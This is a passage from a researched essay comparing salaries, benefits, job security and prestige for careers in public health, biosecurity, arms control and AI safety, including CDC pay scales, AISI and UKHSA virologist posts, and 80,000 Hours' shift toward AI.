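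The nuclear weapons complex and arms-control organisations have nearly opposite recruitment problems. The weapons complex is modernising and competes with technology and energy companies for a limited supply of engineers and cybersecurity specialists. Arms-control organisations have willing applicants but too little money to hire them. A graduate in nuclear engineering may therefore have good prospects in the nuclear sector, while a graduate who wants to negotiate arms reductions finds almost no openings.

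### The federal pay scale

Most civilian staff at the CDC are paid on the General Schedule (GS), a national pay scale with fifteen grades of ten steps each. A job's grade depends on its difficulty and the qualifications it requires. Within a grade, employees normally move up the steps through length of service, and it takes eighteen years to get from the first to the last.

The government then increases the scheduled salary by a percentage that depends on where the employee works (Federal Register, 2026). FedManager's *How Are 2026 GS Pay Scales with Locality Calculated?* explains that this locality adjustment comes from a survey that compares federal pay with what other employers in the area pay for similar work. In Atlanta, where the CDC has its headquarters, the adjustment is 23.79 percent, which raises the salary for the first step of grade 7 from about $43,106 to $53,361.

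The table gives 2026 pay for several CDC jobs at Atlanta rates, from the Office of Personnel Management's *Salary Table 2026-ATL* (2026).

| CDC job | Grade | Annual pay in Atlanta |
|---|---|---|
| Public health associate, first year | GS-7, step 1 | $53,361 |
| Public health associate, second year | GS-9, step 1 | $65,271 |
| Former associate in a permanent post | GS-11 | from $78,972 |
| Epidemic Intelligence Service officer | GS-12, step 3 | $100,964 |
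| Supervisory health scientist | GS-15 | $156,451 to $197,200 |

The associate programme is the most obvious federal job for our graduate. It takes recent graduates, trains them for two years and sends them to health departments and other host sites around the country. CDC's *Associate Salary & Benefits* states that everyone starts on the same grade regardless of experience and that nobody can negotiate. Associates also pay their own moving costs. If she performs well and gets a permanent post afterwards, her salary will have risen by 48 percent in two years, faster than at most think tanks. Her pay would depend on the locality rate at her host site.

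The CDC's Epidemic Intelligence Service trains "disease detectives" to investigate outbreaks. A June 2026 posting requires a doctorate and offers a temporary position from July 2027 to July 2029. The CDC's *Fellow Salary & Benefits* sets starting pay at the same grade and step whatever the officer earned before, with up to $20,000 more for licensed physicians, so a physician in Atlanta would earn about $121,000. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Epidemiologists* lists a median of $275,930 for American physicians and surgeons. A doctor earning the median would give up more than half her income to join.

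CDC's *Supervisory Health Scientist* (2026) vacancy is one of the well-paid exceptions. The salary stops at $197,200 because federal law caps General Schedule pay there, so the top two steps of the highest grade in Atlanta pay the same. Even after a full career, the most an employee on this scale can earn is slightly less than the $200,000 at which many OpenAI roles start.

OPM's *2027 Special Rates for Certain Law Enforcement Personnel* confirms that President Trump froze federal base and locality pay rates for 2027 at their 2026 levels. Employees can still earn more by moving up a step or a grade, but inflation will reduce the real value of pay at each step. Without the freeze, according to the announcement quoted by MeriTalk, a legal formula would have raised locality pay by an average of 20.6 percent and base pay by 3.1 percent. Presidents have overridden this formula for decades, so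 few employees can have expected such a rise. But the formula is meant to bring federal pay closer to what other employers pay, so the size of the increase indicates how far behind federal pay has fallen.

### State and local health departments

State and local governments employ more than half of America's epidemiologists. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, the country had 12,800 epidemiologist jobs in 2025, less than two and a half times Anthropic's current staff. Median pay in May 2025 was $84,410 in state government and $80,680 in local government, compared with $87,220 for all epidemiologists.

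New epidemiologists earn much less than the median. In August 2026, the Georgia Department of Public Health's *Epidemiologist 1* (2026) post paid $55,759 to $58,547 a year for investigating outbreaks in the northeast of the state. It required a master's degree in public health or a related field, or a bachelor's degree and two years' experience. The Texas Department of State Health Services' *Vaccine Preventable Disease Epidemiologist I* post paid $4,020 to $5,178 a month, or about $48,200 to $62,100 a year, for tracking diseases such as measles and whooping cough. It required a master's degree, or a bachelor's degree and one year in epidemiology.

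An epidemiologist with a master's degree can start on about the same salary as a research associate with a bachelor's degree at the Council on Foreign Relations. The epidemiologist has usually paid for one or two more years of study and earned little or nothing during that time.

Promotion doesn't always bring much more money. The Georgia Department of Public Health's *Foodnet Epidemiologist EPI 2*, a 2026 post one grade higher, pays $56,311 to $73,677. It requires two years in the grade below or three years of other experience, yet its minimum salary is only $552 above the first grade's. The Texas Department of State Health Services' *Epidemiology Program Manager* post in Houston pays about $61,200 to $99,700 a year, so even a manager there may earn less than an Epidemic Intelligence Service officer in Atlanta.

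A Georgia state epidemiologist would normally earn more by moving to the CDC, since the lowest GS-11 salary in Atlanta is $5,300 more than the highest salary in the state's second pay grade for epidemiologists. After the recent cuts, the CDC may have no job for her.

### Pensions, student loans and job security

Salaries understate what public employers offer because the benefits can be generous. CDC staff get a traditional pension and a workplace retirement account, the Thrift Savings Plan, to which the government can contribute up to 5 percent of salary. For most employees, the yearly pension is 1 percent of their average salary in their three best-paid consecutive years, multiplied by the number of years they worked. Someone who leaves after five years with an average of $80,000 would get $4,000 a year from age 62.

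This benefit is worth much less to someone unsure about staying. Recent hires contribute 4.4 percent of their pay toward the pension, and those who leave within five years can get their contributions refunded but receive no pension. An Epidemic Intelligence Service officer who leaves for a university after two years gets only that refund. A pension should count more in her choice the longer she expects to stay in government, but very few people know how long they will stay when they are in the first five years of a career.

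Public Service Loan Forgiveness cancels the rest of a borrower's federal student loans after she makes 120 monthly payments while working full-time for a government or a qualifying nonprofit. An epidemiologist who owes $90,000 at 6 percent interest and pays $450 a month under an income-driven repayment plan would cover only the interest. After ten years she would still owe $90,000, and the government would cancel all of it. This is equivalent to an extra $9,000 a year, free of federal tax.

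Loan forgiveness makes public health more competitive with AI companies, whose employees don't qualify, but not with AI safety charities, whose employees usually do. The government cancels the debt all at once at the end of the required public service, so a graduate who leaves for a company after nine years and never returns to public service loses the whole benefit. Graduates without federal loans gain nothing. Perversely, a low salary increases the benefit, because smaller payments leave more debt to cancel. Some lenders give Scoville fellows more modest help by letting them postpone loan payments during the fellowship.

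Public employers could once offer job security in exchange for lower pay, but the cuts of 2025 and 2026 have made that offer much less believable. The CDC lost 30 percent of its staff, according to CBS News' *CDC staffing drops 30% as layoffs, retirements and resignations reshape agency*. That figure includes people who retired or resigned, so it doesn't measure anyone's chance of being fired. But new federal employees are at greater risk than their colleagues because managers can dismiss them more easily during their probationary period.

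Congressional funding no longer guarantees a secure job. The Associated Press's *CDC Has Zombie Programs* (2026) describes programmes on Alzheimer's disease, drowning and rape prevention that Congress still funds but that lack the staff to function. These programmes have little to do with pandemics, but they show that the executive branch can leave a funded programme without staff, and applicants for jobs in outbreak response have to take that into account.

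*CDC hiring plan and more permanent leadership coming soon, director tells staff* (Heckman, 2026) reports that the CDC's leaders said in October that they had nearly finished a plan to replenish its staff, but that employees had heard similar messages since March. The associate programme did take applications for one week in April 2026, according to the CDC's *Associate Eligibility & BEST FIT Model*. Associates who start that year will finish in 2028, and their eligibility for a permanent post will help them only if the CDC is hiring by then.

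State jobs also depend partly on federal money. The Georgia food-borne disease post includes work on funding proposals to the CDC, and Texas makes every job offer conditional on available funds. The Bureau of Labor Statistics still expects the number of epidemiologists to grow by 19 percent between 2025 and 2035, much faster than employment as a whole. Because the occupation is small, that is only 2,400 more jobs, and the Bureau warns that the growth depends on government budgets.

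Nonprofit staff have never had civil-service protection. A biosecurity researcher at a nonprofit can lose her job when a grant ends, just as a government epidemiologist can when a legislature cuts a budget. But because biosecurity philanthropy is growing, the researcher's job may well be the safer of the two for now.

### Why these employers pay so little

These employers have hardly any paying customers, so they have little sales revenue from which to raise salaries. Epidemiologists' pay gives a rough idea of how much commercial buyers raise salaries, because some epidemiologists work for firms that sell research. In scientific research and development services, their median pay is $127,410, about 50 percent more than in state government. Part of this gap must reflect seniority and education, since research jobs more often require a doctorate. But pharmaceutical companies and health insurers,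 unlike county health departments, also use epidemiologists to earn or save money.

Nonprofits rely on donors, and arms control has few. Philanthropic funding for nuclear risk reduction is $40 million to $50 million a year by Gross's estimate, about what Anthropic spends on its own staff every two and a half days. Gross expects the funding to fall further without the MacArthur Foundation, which had provided about 30 percent of it.

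If an employee costs $150,000 a year including benefits, travel and office space (an invented but plausible figure), $45 million pays for 300 people. If each cost 20 percent more, the same budget would pay for 250. A director who believes the field is already too small will find it hard to raise pay when that means cutting one post in six. Biosecurity has more money, with over $150 million in 2026 from Coefficient Giving alone, but employers can spend a larger budget on more people, equipment or projects instead of higher salaries.

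Grants also run out, so employers are cautious about permanent commitments. At the same assumed cost, a grant of $500,000, within the range that Carnegie Corporation of New York awarded nuclear organisations in 2026, would support three people for thirteen months. If the employer gave raises during those months, it would have to keep funding them after the grant ended. Temporary fellowships shift that risk from the employer to the fellow. Seeking new grants also takes staff time. Both the Federation of American Scientists and the Council on Foreign Relations expect their junior nuclear associates to help with grant paperwork, so part of each salary pays for fundraising.

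Public agencies have larger and steadier budgets, but a CDC manager who wants to keep a data scientist has to work within the grade, the locality rate and the legal cap. The law does let OPM set special rates for jobs that are hard to fill, including those for which other employers pay much more. In 2027 OPM will use this power to give law enforcement staff a 3.8 percent raise while most other salaries stay frozen. The government justified the exception by citing the importance of border security and policing, and it has announced no equivalent for people who track epidemics.

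Employers can also keep pay low because enough people want the work. The Scoville Fellowship pays less than $52,000 a year but describes its selection as "extremely competitive", and the CDC capped applications for its senior health scientist vacancy at 100. Some of the low pay therefore reflects people's willingness to accept less money for meaningful work. Employers can fill their posts this way and still lose candidates who have large debts, no family money or a much better offer, and they may never find out who decided not to apply.

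## Comparing pay for the same skills in different fields

AI employers hire more programmers and more senior staff than think tanks or health departments do, and more of their staff live in expensive cities. Their average pay would therefore be higher even if nobody could earn more by switching fields.

In an invented example, every employer pays programmers $200,000, biologists $120,000 and administrators $80,000. An AI group with 60 programmers, 20 biologists and 20 administrators pays an average of $160,000. A biosecurity group with 20 programmers, 50 biologists and 30 administrators pays an average of $124,000. The AI group's average is 29 percent higher only because it has a different mix of staff, and a biologist who moved there would earn the same salary.

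A better test compares similar people doing similar work. Job postings make this possible because AI employers now hire biologists to work on biological risk, and many publish the salary and requirements. Postings give a salary range rather than what the person hired earns, so the midpoints below only approximate actual pay.

### Biologists at Anthropic and at nonprofits

In spring 2026, Inference Jobs' *Biosecurity Jobs* page listed a biological safety research scientist post at Anthropic at $300,000 to $320,000 a year. The year before, SecureBio's *Software Engineer, AI Safety and Biosecurity* post paid $70,000 to $115,000. The midpoint of Anthropic's range was about 3.4 times that of SecureBio's. By July, Anthropic (2026) was advertising up to $405,000, which raises the ratio to 3.8.

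The two jobs have a similar purpose. Anthropic's scientist tests what new models can do in biology and helps build systems that stop people from misusing them. SecureBio's engineer tests new models for dangerous biological knowledge. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have cited SecureBio's tests in the documents they publish about their models.

But the jobs require very different qualifications. Anthropic wants a doctorate in a life science or equivalent professional experience, deep expertise in modern biology and extensive experience in scientific computing. SecureBio asked for one or two years of professional programming and treated a background in biology as a bonus. The scientist could easily have five more years of training than the engineer. The engineer's pay is also uncertain, because a job board listed $80 to $150 an hour at the top of the same advertisement. That would be at least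 $166,000 a year for full-time work, far more than SecureBio pays its scientists, so the annual range is probably correct.

SecureBio's *Genomic Biosecurity Scientist* post is a closer match in training, though the daily work differs. It paid $110,000 to $140,000 in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and required a doctorate in virology or synthetic biology, or equivalent experience. The scientist examines suspicious genetic sequences from wastewater and nasal swabs and judges whether they could come from an engineered pathogen.

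A job at RAND, a nonprofit research institute, involves more closely matched work. RAND advertised for a biologist to run the biological side of its AI evaluation team, at $141,800 to $221,600 for someone with a doctorate and three years' experience. That range includes a supplement RAND pays when staff take vacation. The biologist would manage more than five people and over $10 million of funding, which is more responsibility than Anthropic describes for its scientist.

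Pay also varies among companies. Lila Sciences, which develops AI for science, offers $176,000 to $304,000 for a *Research Scientist I/II, AI Safety, Biological/ Physical Sciences*. OpenAI offers $158,400 to $320,000 plus shares for a *Biosafety Red Teaming Specialist*, who leads attempts to elicit dangerous biological help from the company's models and needs at least eight years' experience.

The table compares the midpoint of Anthropic's July range, $352,500, with the midpoints of the other jobs. It leaves out shares.

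| Job | Main requirement | Pay range | Anthropic's midpoint as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| SecureBio, software engineer | 1–2 years of programming | $70,000–115,000 | 3.8 |
| SecureBio, genomic scientist | Doctorate | $110,000–140,000 | 2.8 |
| SecureBio, metagenomics scientist | Doctorate and 2 years | $130,000–150,000 | 2.5 |
| RAND, biosecurity resident | Doctorate and 3 years | $141,800–221,600 | 1.9 |
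| OpenAI, biosafety specialist | 8 years | $158,400–320,000 | 1.5 |

Comparing jobs with similar training and work therefore cuts the pay gap roughly in half, from a factor of 3.8 to 1.9. Location probably explains little of what remains. Anthropic's job is in San Francisco or New York, which are expensive, but so is Cambridge. RAND advertises a single range for San Francisco, Boston, Washington and Pittsburgh, and doesn't list location among the things it considers when making an offer.

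### Virologists in the British government

Two British government bodies also hire virologists at very different salaries. One is the AI Security Institute (AISI). Its *Research Scientist (Virologist), Chem-Bio* post, which closed in September 2026, pays £65,000 to £145,000 for designing and interpreting tests of what AI models can do with pathogens. The virologist needs a doctorate or equivalent experience and enough understanding of AI to work with the people who test it, but doesn't have to be a machine-learning researcher.

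The other is the UK Health Security Agency (UKHSA), which studies dangerous viruses at Porton Down, near Salisbury. Its *Research Scientist* post there pays £33,422 to £40,731 for laboratory work in molecular virology. AISI's midpoint is 2.8 times as high, but the jobs are again unequal, because UKHSA asks for a first degree and some laboratory experience, while AISI wants a senior expert.

UKHSA's *Pathogen Characterisation* team leader post, also at Porton, is a fairer match. It requires a doctorate and significant experience in microbiology or virology, and pays £56,185 to £66,581. New staff normally start at the bottom of the range.

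AISI has five pay levels for its virologist, and Level 5 looks equivalent to the UKHSA team leader's grade. The Level 5 base salary is £61,620. Government Digital Service's *Senior User Researcher* (2026) post, in the same government department as AISI, has the same base in London and £56,850 elsewhere, and the latter is within £700 of the team leader's starting salary. But AISI adds a "technical allowance" of £43,380 to £53,380, which brings the total to £105,000 to £115,000.

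At the bottom of these ranges, the AISI virologist earns £48,815 more than the team leader at Porton, or 1.9 times as much. The allowance accounts for 89 percent of the difference, the London location for about 10 percent, and the two departments' slightly different pay scales for the rest. AISI's *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI* page says that staff receive the allowance in their monthly pay and can spend it as they like, so it is effectively ordinary salary.

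The pension narrows the gap a little. Both employers contribute 28.97 percent of salary, but AISI applies the rate only to base salary. With those contributions, the virologist's total is about £122,900 and the team leader's is about £72,500, a ratio of 1.7.

The Francis Crick Institute's *Postdoctoral Fellow* (2026) post, for research on evolution and generative AI at a large biomedical institute in London, starts at £47,500, which is £17,500 less than the lowest salary AISI offers its virologist. A doctorate and a London location therefore don't explain AISI's pay by themselves. Working conditions don't explain why AISI pays more than Porton either. If pay made up for harder conditions, Porton would pay more, because its team leader has to be on site every day and works with some of the most dangerous pathogens, while the AISI virologist can work from home two days a week.

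AISI pays the allowance because it competes with AI companies for technical staff. The Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) describes a pilot in which the Commission worked with AISI on a special route for hiring scarce specialists. The Commission has since extended the approach to other organisations.

### Five years with two offers

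Salary is only part of what an offer is worth. Suppose our graduate has just finished a doctorate in virology and has two offers, one from Anthropic in San Francisco at $300,000 and one from SecureBio in Cambridge at $125,000. The salaries come from the ranges above, but everything else in this example is an assumption.

Anthropic also gives her stock units worth $150,000 a year as they vest, at the share price on the day she joins, and tops them up so that she still receives $150,000 in the fifth year. She pays 37 percent tax on her Anthropic salary, 48 percent on her shares and 28 percent on her SecureBio salary. She spends $60,000 a year in San Francisco or $50,000 in Cambridge, and gets no raises in either job.

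She also has federal student loans, and ten years of payments while working for a nonprofit would cancel $60,000 of debt. Five years at SecureBio gets her halfway, so the example includes a $30,000 benefit at the end of the fifth year. This is generous, since she may not stay the full ten years. She discounts future money at 5 percent a year, so $105 next year is worth $100 to her now.

The value of an offer, V, is then

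V = Σ (S + fE − C) / (1 + r)ᵗ + L / (1 + r)⁵

where the sum runs over years t = 1 to 5. S is her salary after tax, E the after-tax value of the shares that vest that year, C her living costs, L the credit for loan forgiveness and r the discount rate. The fraction f, between zero and one, is how much of the shares' value she counts, given that the price may fall or she may leave before they vest.

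At SecureBio, she takes home $90,000 a year and has $40,000 left after living costs. Five years of those savings are worth about $173,000 today, and the loan credit adds $23,500. At Anthropic, she takes home $189,000 a year in salary and has $129,000 left after living costs, plus up to $78,000 a year in shares.

| Shares counted at | Anthropic offer | SecureBio offer | Ratio | Ratio without subtracting living costs |
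|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | $559,000 | $197,000 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Half value | $727,000 | $197,000 | 3.7 | 2.4 |
| Full value | $896,000 | $197,000 | 4.6 | 2.8 |

Even if the shares are worthless, she would be about $360,000 better off at Anthropic after five years, in today's money. If they hold their value, the difference is about $700,000. A value of zero is probably too pessimistic, since she would get nothing from them only if she left before any vested or the price collapsed. In the half-value case, the price halves just after she joins and stays there.

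Her Anthropic salary is 2.4 times her SecureBio salary before tax and 2.1 times after it, but rent and food take up more than half of her take-home pay at SecureBio and less than a third at Anthropic. The ratio of what she can save is therefore much larger than the ratio of what she earns. This will matter to someone who wants to buy a house or support relatives, while someone content to live on $90,000 a year may hardly notice the difference.

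Loan forgiveness matters less. Without it, the pay ratio with shares valued at zero would be 3.2 instead of 2.8. Discounting hardly changes the ratio, because both jobs pay at a steady rate. It would matter more if one employer paid little at first and much more later.

A better nonprofit offer would change the result considerably. If she had the experience for RAND's job and could get $180,000 in Boston, with 30 percent going to tax and the other assumptions unchanged, Anthropic's offer would be worth 1.6 times as much as RAND's if the shares were worth nothing, and 2.5 times as much if they were worth their full value.

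### Skill, employer and risk

In the American postings, skill and type of employer contribute roughly equally to the original gap, a factor of 3.8 between SecureBio's engineer and Anthropic's scientist. The midpoint of the pay range roughly doubles from SecureBio's engineer to RAND's biologist, and most of that increase probably reflects a doctorate, experience and the responsibility of running a team. It nearly doubles again from RAND's biologist to Anthropic's scientist, although the work and the training required are similar.

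Some of what looks like an employer effect may still be a difference in skill. Anthropic can choose from more applicants, and two people with the same doctorate can differ greatly in ability. Job postings don't include the data to measure this, which would take pay records that follow the same people as they change employers.

Everyone in these comparisons works on biological risk, so the risk itself explains none of the gap. Other postings suggest that working on AI risk adds little to pay when the employer and the type of job stay the same. AISI advertised a job leading its work on pay and reward at £44,620, with no technical allowance. That is within the £41,983 to £48,128 range for UKHSA's *Senior Scientist* post at Porton, which is on the same civil-service grade. An administrator therefore seems to gain little or no pay by moving from work on viruses to work on AI, although a virologist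 who makes that move can nearly double her salary.

Machine-learning skill doesn't explain the premium in AISI's published pay either. AISI's *Research Scientist (Biological Models), Chem-Bio* post requires a strong background in machine learning and has the same pay levels as the virologist's post. AISI may place the machine-learning researcher higher within those levels, but it doesn't reserve the allowance for people who can train models.

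SecureBio doesn't appear to pay extra for AI work. Its *Bioinformatics Engineer* post, on the pathogen-detection project, paid $110,000 to $150,000, more than its software engineering job testing AI models. This is weak evidence, because the detection job may well have been more senior.

The two British employers, AISI and UKHSA, are both public bodies on closely related pay scales, which complicates the idea of an "employer effect". They compete with different employers for staff. AISI risks losing a virologist who understands AI to a company that pays several times a civil-service salary, and the government has let AISI respond. UKHSA also loses people, but mostly to universities, hospitals and drug companies, whose offers it can more often match or ignore.

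AI companies also pay nuclear specialists well. Axios' *Help wanted* (2026) found 32 openings at Anthropic for people to prevent misuse of its models, including an analyst of radiological and nuclear harms, with pay in the middle to upper $200,000s. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's senior nuclear post pays at most about $172,000. A physicist who knows how weapons programmes work can therefore earn much more by helping to stop a chatbot from sharing that knowledge than by advising governments on arms control.

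Pay still differs between fields. Anthropic pays for work that makes its own models safer to sell. It has no job for someone who wants to negotiate a treaty, run a stockpile of masks or trace an outbreak, so anyone set on that work has to accept what nonprofits and governments pay. People in other fields can earn the higher salary only if their skills are useful to an AI company and they are willing to work for one.

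### Biologists who move but stay on biological risk

A biologist hired by an AI company may still be working on biological risk. Anthropic wants the scientist it hires to know the Biological Weapons Convention and the rules for handling dangerous pathogens, and to build systems that detect misuse without blocking legitimate researchers. Axios reports that Dario Amodei has named biological attacks as the most worrying misuse of AI. It also reports that OpenAI has a job for a researcher on biological and chemical risks that pays $295,000 to $445,000, excluding shares.

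Counting people by employer would therefore exaggerate the loss to biosecurity. If a scientist left SecureBio for Anthropic but kept trying to prevent an engineered pandemic, the count would show one fewer person working on pandemics and one more working on AI.

However, her work at Anthropic would cover a narrower part of the problem. She would make it harder for someone to get help from one company's models, while at SecureBio she would help detect a new pathogen whether or not its makers had used AI. The move may do more good than harm if most of the danger comes from people who couldn't build a weapon without AI. But if it comes from states or skilled groups that already have the knowledge, the move takes a needed person out of biosecurity.

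## Why AI work carries more prestige in effective-altruist and technical circles

Pay can't explain all of AI's appeal. AI safety nonprofits pay much less than frontier companies, yet one AI safety organisation received 670 applications for a single job in special projects. Many of those applicants must have cared about the work, but biosecurity and arms control also offer work that matters at nonprofit salaries. AI work has the added attraction that peers and future employers in effective altruism and technical fields tend to think highly of it.

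### How a field gains standing

A newcomer can rarely judge for herself how much a field matters, so she relies on people and organisations she already respects. If a career adviser tells her that AI is the world's most pressing problem, she will have some respect for AI work before she meets anyone who does it.

Selective programmes let people show that they are good at the work. A fellowship that accepts fewer than one applicant in twenty has already done some of a later employer's screening, and the employer may trust that selection more than a stronger but unfamiliar record. One person who hires for AI safety recalled four successful recruits with less familiar backgrounds, and thought the organisation could easily have passed over two or three of them. This is one person's recollection, but it suggests why a well-known programme helps on a CV.

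Successful people also attract each other. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) reports that Google lost two prominent researchers in a single month. John Jumper, who won a Nobel Prize in Chemistry, went to Anthropic, and Noam Shazeer went to OpenAI. A young biochemist who hears that Jumper has joined an AI company may reasonably conclude that the work there is interesting, and may also want to work with people like him.

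Finally, newcomers copy those who came before them. Copying can be sensible for each person and still mislead the group, in what economists call an information cascade. Suppose either AI or biosecurity is the better field to enter, and each graduate's own research points to the right one 70 percent of the time. Graduates choose one after another, see only what earlier graduates chose, and toss a coin when the evidence is evenly balanced. If the first two choose AI, the third should choose it too, even if her own research favours biosecurity, because the two earlier choices outweigh it. Everyone after her should also choose AI, whatever their own research favours.

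In this invented example, the crowd settles on the worse field about a quarter of the time, while a single graduate who ignored everyone else would be wrong 30 percent of the time. The choices of a thousand people are therefore hardly better evidence than the judgement of one. Real graduates can do better because they also hear each other's reasons and new evidence arrives. But if most people in a field followed others into it, their number is still weak evidence of its importance.

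80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* cites a Coefficient Giving survey of several hundred people in AI safety. Over 60 percent named a specific fieldbuilding project, such as a course or fellowship meant to bring people into the field, as one of the most important factors in their choice of path. Such a project might have given them good arguments, useful skills, impressive friends or a credential, and the figure doesn't distinguish between these influences.

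### What changed at 80,000 Hours

80,000 Hours has ranked AI as its top problem since 2016, but for years it also investigated careers in many other areas. In March 2025 it announced that it would put its "proactive effort" into helping the world get safely through the arrival of AGI, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. It thought that AGI was plausible by 2030, that there was still time to influence the relevant laws and norms, and that it had too few staff to cover AI well while writing about everything else. The version of the announcement on its website, *We’re shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025), gave a looser date, "within the next decade".

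The change affected writers for the 80,000 Hours website more than its advisers, who already gave priority to people interested in AI, because each article on another subject took time away from AI. 80,000 Hours kept its old articles online but warned that it might promote them less, and said it would do "little to no investigation" of careers in areas unrelated to AI. It acknowledged that those areas would become more neglected, and suggested that somebody else might start a careers service for biosecurity and nuclear security.

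It didn't abandon either subject. The staff said they would ask how much a piece of work helps AI go better, rather than how much it has to do with AI, and they still planned to give advice on biosecurity in a world with advanced AI. But to a reader, a job detecting pathogens now looks worthwhile partly because of its connection to AI, even though a natural pandemic would kill people whether or not AI was involved.

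The 80,000 Hours job board changed in the same way. It switched from highlighting the top organisations in each problem area to highlighting those with promising opportunities for making AGI go well, including some in biosecurity, according to the organisation's review of 2023 to mid-2025 (80,000 Hours, 2025). This is why the board recommends the Nuclear Threat Initiative under an AI heading.

Such choices matter because so many people in the movement use 80,000 Hours. In 2024 its job board published about 5,500 vacancies, which users clicked more than 960,000 times, and its advisers held 1,317 calls. In that year's EA Survey, 59 percent of respondents said 80,000 Hours was important in getting them involved in effective altruism, a higher share than for any other influence. The organisation also tries to influence esteem directly, listing "raising the status of relevant ideas" among the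 aims of its video programme. The programme's first long film, about a scenario in which AI develops rapidly, had 5.1 million views by the time of the review.

In July 2026, 80,000 Hours narrowed its job board further by no longer posting mid-career and senior jobs in global health, animal welfare and climate change. *Why we're increasing the AI focus of our job board* (2026) explains that recent AI progress convinced the board's manager that experienced people would do much more good working on AI. 80,000 Hours still posts junior jobs in those areas, but mainly to help people build skills they can later use on AI. It planned no changes for biosecurity and nuclear security, and called biosecurity "robustly good" even apart from its connections to AI.

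About 88 percent of the board's users since the 2025 shift had clicked only or mostly on jobs relevant to advanced AI, compared with 8 percent who clicked only or mostly on other jobs. The board had been highlighting AI jobs throughout that period, so these figures don't measure what people would choose from a neutral list. The AI-relevant category may also include biosecurity jobs, since 80,000 Hours counts biosecurity among the risks that AI affects.

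The job board is still useful to graduates who already want to work on pandemics. In a partial count, Conor Barnes, who runs it, found that at least 144 of the biosecurity jobs it posted in 2025 were open to people with less than five years' experience. The shift probably matters more to graduates who haven't yet chosen a risk, because the organisation used to compare many problems for them and has now decided which one to prioritise.

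One critic of the 2025 announcement called that a serious loss, because newer and smaller services can't quickly replace a brand people have trusted for thirteen years. The critic also argued that if AGI is only five years away, the world needs nuclear and biosecurity specialists to do their best work now, whether or not they accept that forecast. An 80,000 Hours staff member largely agreed that those specialists are valuable, but replied that the organisation had to decide where its own next efforts would do the most good, and that its website hadn't conveyed how urgent its staff thought AI was.

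### What members of the movement prioritise

The EA Survey asks people in effective altruism how much of the movement's resources each cause should get, from none to "top priority". Pedersen and Moss report about 1,850 responses in *EA Survey 2024 cause prioritization*.

| Cause | Top priority | Top or near-top priority |
|---|---|---|
| AI risks | 35% | about 70% |
| Global health and poverty | 30% | about 70% |
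| Biosecurity | 15% | 62% |
| Animal welfare | 21% | about 55% |

Biosecurity is well regarded in these circles, but few people rank it first. Members are more than twice as likely to name AI as the most important problem as they are to name biosecurity.

The gap in ratings between AI and both biosecurity and nuclear security has widened. *EA Survey cause prioritization*, which covers the 2022 survey and a 2023 supplement, found that ratings of AI, biosecurity, nuclear security and animal welfare had all risen in the preceding years. Between 2022 and 2024, only AI and animal welfare rose further, while biosecurity fell and nuclear security continued a decline that Pedersen and Moss date from 2020.

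People who described themselves as highly engaged in effective altruism rated AI higher than less engaged people did, but the two groups differed little in how they rated biosecurity and nuclear security. If the most engaged members run the campus groups and give the talks, newcomers will hear a more AI-centred view than the average member holds.

These ratings measure esteem only indirectly. A member can believe AI should get the most money and still admire a friend who investigates outbreaks. The survey also records what people think the movement should do, which may differ from the job they would take.

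### Members' accounts of status

Members of the effective-altruist movement have complained for years that status influences people's choice of cause, though their anecdotes can't show how common this is. In 2018, someone who worked at a central effective-altruist organisation complained that being "cool" in the movement meant working on whatever was new and fashionable, and that people were forcing themselves into roles that didn't suit them. This person's examples of fashionable work were AI safety, lab-grown meat and biosecurity, so biosecurity has been fashionable too. Another member said that people struggle to tell whether they took a job because it was their best option or because others thought it was high status.

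*The soul of EA is in trouble*, a 2025 essay, describes a retreat of about 25 people held by a former effective-altruism group. Nearly all of it was about technical AI safety and AI policy, with "some lip service to biosecurity". The retreat is partly fictionalised, so it isn't evidence of what any particular group did. The essay blames social signals, arguing that the movement's most important people now run smart think tanks and meet officials about AI, and that community organisers try to make their members resemble these people as quickly as possible, skipping the comparison of causes that first led the movement to AI.

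A commenter on the essay added that people in the movement could once gain status by reducing risk, because their peers admired that. As AI safety groups seek influence outside the movement, their staff meet people who admire other things, such as better products or involvement in current political debates. Staff who keep pursuing status among these people can drift away from the goal of reducing risk without noticing. *Prestige Maxing is Killing the AI Safety Field* makes a similar complaint in one sentence, that researchers do elaborate work to impress their peers instead of the "boring grunt work" of lobbying in Washington.

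Other members disagree. One replied that the people with the highest status in effective altruism publish influential books and research or change policy, so status follows impact fairly well. If that is right, copying respected people will often lead a newcomer to useful work. But influential books and policies are easier to notice than a pandemic that didn't happen, so even a community that sincerely rewards impact may undervalue people who prevent disasters.

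### Clay's argument about research fellowships

In 2025 Chris Clay argued that fellowships create a status loop within AI safety that favours research over other jobs. Clay had completed a selective pre-university fellowship, then spent six months applying unsuccessfully for others. By Clay's count, only three of the more than 20 full-time AI safety fellowships were for people who didn't want to become researchers.

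Because most AI safety programmes train researchers, newcomers see research as the normal way into the field and a fellowship as the sign of success. Fellows are more likely to stay, so former research fellows make up a large part of the field. When they or their colleagues later hire a manager or a policy specialist, they see a research fellowship as proof of commitment and ability. An experienced manager from a technology company has no equivalent proof, even if she has spent her evenings running an AI safety group. Newcomers see who gets hired and conclude that they need a research fellowship whatever job they want, so more of them apply.

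Clay thought this left the field short of people who can lead, persuade and organise, relying on a survey of 25 leaders in effective altruism. Clay reported that these leaders most wanted people with skills in leadership, policy and media. The survey appears to be Rethink Priorities' *Meta Coordination Forum 2024 talent need survey*, which covered attendees of a single meeting. A shorter version sent to other organisations drew only seven responses, so the survey is weak evidence of what employers beyond that meeting needed.

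An experienced employer in the field disputed parts of the argument, saying that leadership and strategy probably have the highest status in AI safety and that policy expertise ranks high too. The employer would also choose a former researcher over a professional manager without technical knowledge, because it is easier to teach a researcher to manage than to teach a manager enough about AI to set priorities. If so, employers have a good reason to prefer former fellows.

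Clay's own figures also complicate the argument, because none of the fellowships for non-researchers accepted more than 2 percent of applicants, while the research ones accepted up to 5 percent. Plenty of people were evidently willing to do other work, but there were too few programmes to train them.

*AI safety undervalues founders*, also from 2025, finds a similar "status gradient" that favours researchers and prolific writers over people who start organisations. Its author runs an AI safety organisation and acknowledges the conflict of interest. A commenter replied that founding an organisation is already fairly high status, at least once it seems to be succeeding. People in the same small field disagree about which of its jobs carry the most prestige, so confident claims about how prestige differs between fields call for caution.

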